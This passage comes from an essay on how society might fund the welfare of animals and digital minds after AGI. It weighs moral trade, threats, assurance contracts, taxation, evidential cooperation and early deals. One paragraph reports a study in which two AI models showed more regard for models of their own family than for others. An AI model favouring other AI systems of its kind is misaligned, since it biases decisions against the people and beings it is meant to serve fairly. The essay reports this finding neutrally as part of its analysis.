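Lawmakers have mostly sided with the sceptics. Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills to declare AI non-conscious, deny it legal personhood or do something similar, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The bill's sponsor said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood*). The main motives are religious belief, child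 safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for the harm AI does, so the votes don't directly measure indifference to suffering. Denying AI legal personhood also needn't rule out protecting it, since animals aren't legal persons and laws still protect them from cruelty. But a law declaring that AI cannot be conscious removes the main reason for protecting it at all.

Doubt about which systems can suffer need not prevent a large group from funding their welfare. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a system has experiences might value helping it a tenth as much as if they were certain. In a group of millions, a tenth of a small concern can still be well above 1/*n*. Opposition is harder to overcome than doubt. Suleyman thinks concern for AI makes it dangerous, so he would see helping digital minds as harmful, and it would not be a consensus good. There is decent evidence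 that many people care enough about farm animals for free riding to matter, but nobody has shown this yet for digital minds.

### What would people fund together?

Even people who care about animals and digital minds may care more about a cause they share with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, nationalists value their nation 100 times as much as the consensus good, so they would rather pool their money with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. In general, people prefer the smaller pool if its size multiplied by how much they value its cause is greater than the same product for the larger pool. These nationalists would therefore join the global pool only if there were fewer than 100 million of them.

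The consensus good has at least some advantage over the nation because it appeals to more people. Animals and digital minds wouldn't have this advantage over humans, because every human could contribute to either pool. Suppose that all 10 billion people value a happy human-like mind ten times as much as an equally happy mind of another kind. Both pools then have the same number of potential contributors, so that number doesn't affect how the money is split. If preferences are linear, all the money goes to human-like minds unless other minds can flourish more than ten times as much on each dollar. With diminishing returns, other minds would get a share.

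Forethought worries about this kind of favouritism, which could also affect which digital minds get funded. A simulated person or a charming chatbot might attract money while a more unfamiliar system with a greater capacity for suffering got none. Research on farm animals is already uneven in a similar way. Woolley and his coauthors found far fewer American studies of the welfare of chickens raised for meat than of laying hens, and saw no good reason for the gap, since the two are very similar birds.

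Giving AI systems a say in how the money is spent might not remove the bias. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five AI models treated other models. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more apparent regard for models in their own family than for others. The study measured only behaviour, so we can't tell whether concern for the other models' welfare caused this.

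People might also agree on something that does no one any good. Forethought imagines them leaving large regions of space as nature preserves, which it counts as worthless, or coordinating to punish wrongdoers excessively, which it counts as worse than nothing. It would rather they spent the money on themselves, since their own enjoyment is worth at least a little. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values don't directly conflict. But a person can love wilderness without caring how the animals in it fare, and someone who thinks most wild animals suffer more than they flourish would consider a preserve full of them worse than empty space.

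## Can trade, contracts or taxes get the welfare funded?

People can make deals about animals or digital minds without agreeing about them. Someone who cares a lot can pay someone who barely cares to behave differently, and both can be happy with the result. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote about such deals in 2015 and called them moral trade. In a moral trade, people with different moral views make an exchange that improves the world by each of their views. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. The exchange can also involve money. For instance, someone who cares about farm animals could pay a shop to sell meat alternatives at a discount.

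### Paying people who don't care

In the 2025 essay's bargain, a minority pays everyone else to treat digital minds better. The minority can afford this only if better treatment is cheap. As a made-up example, suppose all wealth goes into running digital minds, the minority owns 5% of it, and decent treatment adds 1% to the running costs. The minority could then cover everyone else's extra costs with about a fifth of its wealth. If decent treatment added 10%, those extra costs would be nearly twice the minority's entire wealth.

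MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that trade could end factory farming if people had much better ways to make deals. He thought vegetarians might lack the bargaining power to end animal farming altogether. But most meat eaters don't want animals to suffer, so they would probably accept much less compensation for giving up cruel farms than for giving up meat.

Trade does less for someone who wants to fill galaxies with flourishing beings if the other side also has goals of unlimited scale. Suppose two people each own a galaxy, and one wants as much pleasure as possible while the other wants as much freedom as possible. They could agree to create beings in both galaxies who are both blissful and free. Forethought points out that even if these beings were almost perfect by both standards, each person would get only about twice as much of what they want. A hundredfold gain would require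 a way of life that was nearly ideal by 100 different moral views, and there probably isn't one.

In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib object that this argument treats total resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and together they could reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. They are right that people with linear preferences can gain from such trades. But each side only gets more of what it already wanted, so animals and digital minds benefit only if one side wanted to help them.

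The buyers can also free ride on each other, because when one pays for better treatment, the others benefit without paying. Moral trade therefore works better when a few people care intensely than when nearly everyone cares a little, as in Christiano's kingdom.

### Threats

Paying people to stop being cruel gives others a reason to threaten cruelty. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that if donors pay to close factory farms, someone can announce plans to open the worst one possible and wait for an offer. The donors can't easily tell this person from a farmer who would have built the farm anyway. MacAskill said this kind of extortion was his biggest worry about a future that relies on trade between many powerful people.

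In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. The threat makes Bob worse off whatever he does. If he pays, she spends his money on things he doesn't value, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that threats needn't succeed often to do great damage. If creating suffering takes fewer resources than creating enough happiness to make up for it, carrying out threats with a small share of resources could cancel most of the good done with the rest.

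Pooling money could make this problem worse, because a group that can act together on what it values is also easier to threaten with something all its members hate. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor accept this but don't expect the group to be worse off overall by its own standards. They think pooling might be bad for people who mainly want to prevent suffering, who would bear the risk of threats but get less of the benefit. Many people who worry about farm animals are probably in that position.

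### Assurance contracts

Even if very capable AI makes bargaining almost effortless, the free-rider problem remains, because anyone who stays out of a deal still enjoys the result. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI will make it easier to check information, monitor compliance and commit to contracts, and that as the obstacles to bargaining nearly disappear, people will reach efficient outcomes. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor began with similar hopes for voluntary contracts but mostly gave them up.

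An assurance contract is meant to get around this problem. Each person promises to pay only if enough others make the same promise, so nobody risks paying for a project that fails. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free ride, because a single refusal cancels it. But that also makes it very fragile. If each of 1,000 people is independently 99.9% likely to sign, all of them sign only 37% of the time. With 10,000 people, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

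Forethought therefore modelled a contract that needs only 90% of people to sign. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each values a dollar spent on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. Anyone who signs promises $1. If at least 900 sign, the good receives $900, worth $9 to each person. If fewer sign, nobody pays. Everyone decides without knowing what the others will do.

For any one person, signing brings a net gain of $8 if exactly 899 others sign, because the contract would otherwise have failed. It wastes $1 if 900 or more others sign, and makes no difference if fewer than 899 do. So people are indifferent between signing and not signing when

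8 × Pr(exactly 899 others sign) = Pr(at least 900 others sign)

This is true when everyone signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds about 33% of the time. The same method gives these results for larger populations:

| People | Value of a shared dollar compared with a private one | What success is worth to each person, for a payment of $1 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
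| 1,000 | 1% | $9 | about 33% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | $90,000 | about 99% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | $900 | about 0.1% |

Forethought lists the last probability as 0.001%, but its equation gives about 0.1%. Either way, the contract almost always fails, even though everyone would gladly pay $1 for something worth $900 to them.

The contract fails because one signature rarely decides the outcome. Among 100 million people, the number who sign typically varies by about 3,000 through chance alone, so the probability that one person's signature is decisive is at most about 1 in 7,500. By the same equation, the contract has an even chance of succeeding only if success would be worth about $3,800 to each person.

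Real people may be more willing to sign than the model predicts. People who give because it feels good might sign without asking whether their signature is decisive. It would also be stable for exactly 900 of the 1,000 people to sign, since each signer knows the contract would fail if they withdrew. But someone would have to choose the 900, and everybody would rather be among the 100 who pay nothing.

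Other voluntary schemes have similar problems. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a small bonus if the contract fails, but the bonus doesn't stop people from free riding in the hope that it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which Christiano was keen on in 2020, attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that certain voluntary schemes in which people decide once cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute to a public good from which nobody can be excluded. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think a scheme with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed, might work, but they spent less time on schemes of that kind.

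Advanced technology could also create a new way to free ride. Suppose an AI could read people's preferences perfectly and offered a contract to exactly those who cared about digital minds. Pretending not to care would no longer work, but someone who expected the offer could edit their own mind so that they really didn't care. The AI would leave them out of the contract, and the others would pay for the help that person had originally wanted digital minds to get. But everyone who cares has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, the help goes unfunded.

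The organiser could commit in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, and to cancel the contract if any of them refused. Editing one's mind to avoid paying would then be self-defeating. But people could try to edit themselves before the organiser made the commitment, so each side would have a reason to act first. Forethought doesn't estimate how many people would want to alter their own values to save money, and the number is hard to predict.

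### Taxes and majorities

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that taxation is the best approach for now. They see this as a reason to keep a government, or a fairly small number of governments, with the power to tax after AGI. Unlike a contract, a tax doesn't depend on anyone's signature being decisive. A vote for it is a vote to make everyone pay, which may be why many Californians who bought eggs from caged hens were willing to ban those eggs. Taxpayers also can't lower their bill by editing away their concern for animals. Social norms can make people pay too, but Forethought expects social pressure to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands, and its own example requires billions of contributors.

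Taxes also take money from people who don't care about the cause. Christiano would be happy to exempt purely selfish people, but he points out that a government can't just ask people whether they want to pay more tax.

A bigger problem is that a majority may not want to help. If 5% of voters care intensely about digital minds and the rest don't care at all, a tax to support those minds will lose, however much the 5% would gain from it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that people might vote mainly to show loyalty to a group, or that majorities could ban things that only a minority values highly. A ban on creating digital minds, for example, would stop people from creating flourishing ones even with their own money.

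A minority that cares intensely about an issue can sometimes get its way by trading votes. As Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out, legislators routinely agree to support each other's bills, and American voters can in effect swap votes legally, though they can't sell them. This is moral trade within a democracy, and the resulting law binds everyone, including members of the minority who would otherwise have let the others pay.

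Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about democracy. They object that the 2026 note considers only which public goods voters demand, while political leaders have their own reasons to provide them. Their argument comes from selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who needs a few generals can buy them off with private favours. A leader who needs half the electorate can't afford to bribe each voter, but can win support more cheaply by providing roads, schools and other goods that benefit everyone.

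That is a good reason to expect democracies to fund public goods in general, but a weaker reason to expect them to fund animal welfare. Leaders gain support from kinder farms only as much as voters value them, and most voters probably value roads and schools more. Under the theory, leaders also have no reason to please animals, or digital minds that can't vote.

Letting digital minds vote would give leaders a reason to care about them, but Goldstein and Salib warn that whoever could afford the most computing power could then buy an election, because AIs are cheap to copy and their makers can shape their preferences. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, and capping the total share of votes that other AIs can have. They also want AIs with goals of their own to have legal rights, including protection against abuse. If such an AI owned what it earned,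 it could pay for its own upkeep, but this would not help one that couldn't earn a living.

A constitutional ban on cruelty to animals or digital minds could also protect them without giving them a vote, and an ordinary majority could not repeal it. But people would first have to care enough to adopt it.

Governments can also free ride on each other. Christiano imagines that everyone in rich countries cares equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might then send 10% of its redistribution abroad, though everyone would prefer an international agreement to send 50%. Digital minds could be especially hard for one country to protect, since a company facing strict rules might run them in another country.

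### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, would avoid free riding without a government. An agent practicing ECL cooperates with distant agents it cannot affect, because its choice is evidence of what similar reasoners choose. These distant agents might live in galaxies too far away for any signal to reach, or in other universes, if those exist.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend a dollar on copies of themselves or on a consensus good. If they choose the copies, this is evidence that huge numbers of similar reasoners elsewhere are also buying copies of *themselves*, which are worth nothing to this person. If they choose the consensus good, it is evidence that the others are choosing it too, and this person values the good wherever it exists. Forethought measures the advantage of giving with a ratio:

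number of correlated agents who share one's consensus values ÷ number of correlated agents who share one's idiosyncratic values

The people in Forethought's example value a dollar spent on copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the consensus good, so they should give if this ratio is above five billion. Even a weak correlation can be enough. If each distant agent's choice is only 1% correlated with one's own, a hundred times as many agents make up for it, and Forethought thinks the number could be vastly larger than that.

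This reasoning removes the temptation to free ride, because anyone who follows it would see keeping their own money as evidence that similar reasoners are keeping theirs. It would also work for a single ruler who owned everything on Earth, whereas taxes and contracts need many people to share the cost.

This depends on several disputed assumptions, including that the distant agents exist in enormous numbers and that evidential decision theory is right. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that is the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theorists think only the effects of a choice should count. Nothing a person does can change what happens in an unreachable galaxy, so they would say that the person gives up a dollar's worth of copies for a dollar's worth of something they value far less. Evidential theorists reply that people who accept this argument should expect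 similar reasoners to accept it too, and so expect everyone to end up with less of what they want.

The ratio also shrinks if agents who reason alike tend to want the same idiosyncratic things. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how strong this tendency is. Finally, the person has to care about what happens in places they will never see. Someone who only wants hens on Earth to live better gains nothing from kindness in another galaxy.

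Even if ECL works, it may not fund animals or digital minds. Forethought hopes that cooperating with aliens would favour things that many kinds of minds value, and so reduce the bias towards human-like minds. But it recognises that the interests shared by civilisations capable of ECL might mostly be survival, growth and knowledge.

### Deals made early

Some deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, just as a house can be insured against lightning only before it is struck. Forethought applies this idea to the arrival of very capable AI. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If the value of resources grows with their logarithm, this gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. Once one of them is clearly winning,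 it has less reason to agree. Such a deal would keep power from ending up with a single government that might not care about animals, though it would not help animals directly.

Individuals could make deals that help animals more directly. In another of Forethought's examples, Clara cares more than David about having money if it turns out that money can greatly reduce wild animal suffering. They agree that David will pay Clara if it can, and Clara will pay David if it can't. People could make similar bets about which theory of consciousness is right, judged by an AI that both sides trust. Those who care about digital minds would then have more money if those minds turned out to be conscious.

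Early deals still have a free-rider problem. When Clara makes her bet, everyone else who cares about wild animals benefits without risking anything. Forethought suggests that many of these people could each agree to stake a little, but any of them could hold out for better terms, and agreement gets harder as the group grows.

It may also be hard to make people keep their promises. Most wealth in a post-AGI world may not exist yet, and courts in common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that hasn't been made. People could bet with money they already have if governments auction off the stars, but if governments give everyone an equal share instead, today's money may be too small a part of the total to matter. Countries have no court above them. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful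 parties have often broken such deals once they could. Forethought replies that the two sides could grow in step, so that neither becomes strong enough to break the deal safely, or that they could build AI systems to enforce it, but it is unsure whether this would work.

People might also sign away too much before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most sold them almost immediately for very little. Forethought suggests limiting what anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future resources, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

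Uncertainty about the future could make people more generous towards digital minds than towards animals. Someone who doesn't yet know whether they will own thousands of digital workers might accept rules that they would later oppose. Someone who hopes to upload their own mind to a computer has a selfish reason to want protection for minds like theirs. People have no similar reason to protect animals, because they don't expect to become one.
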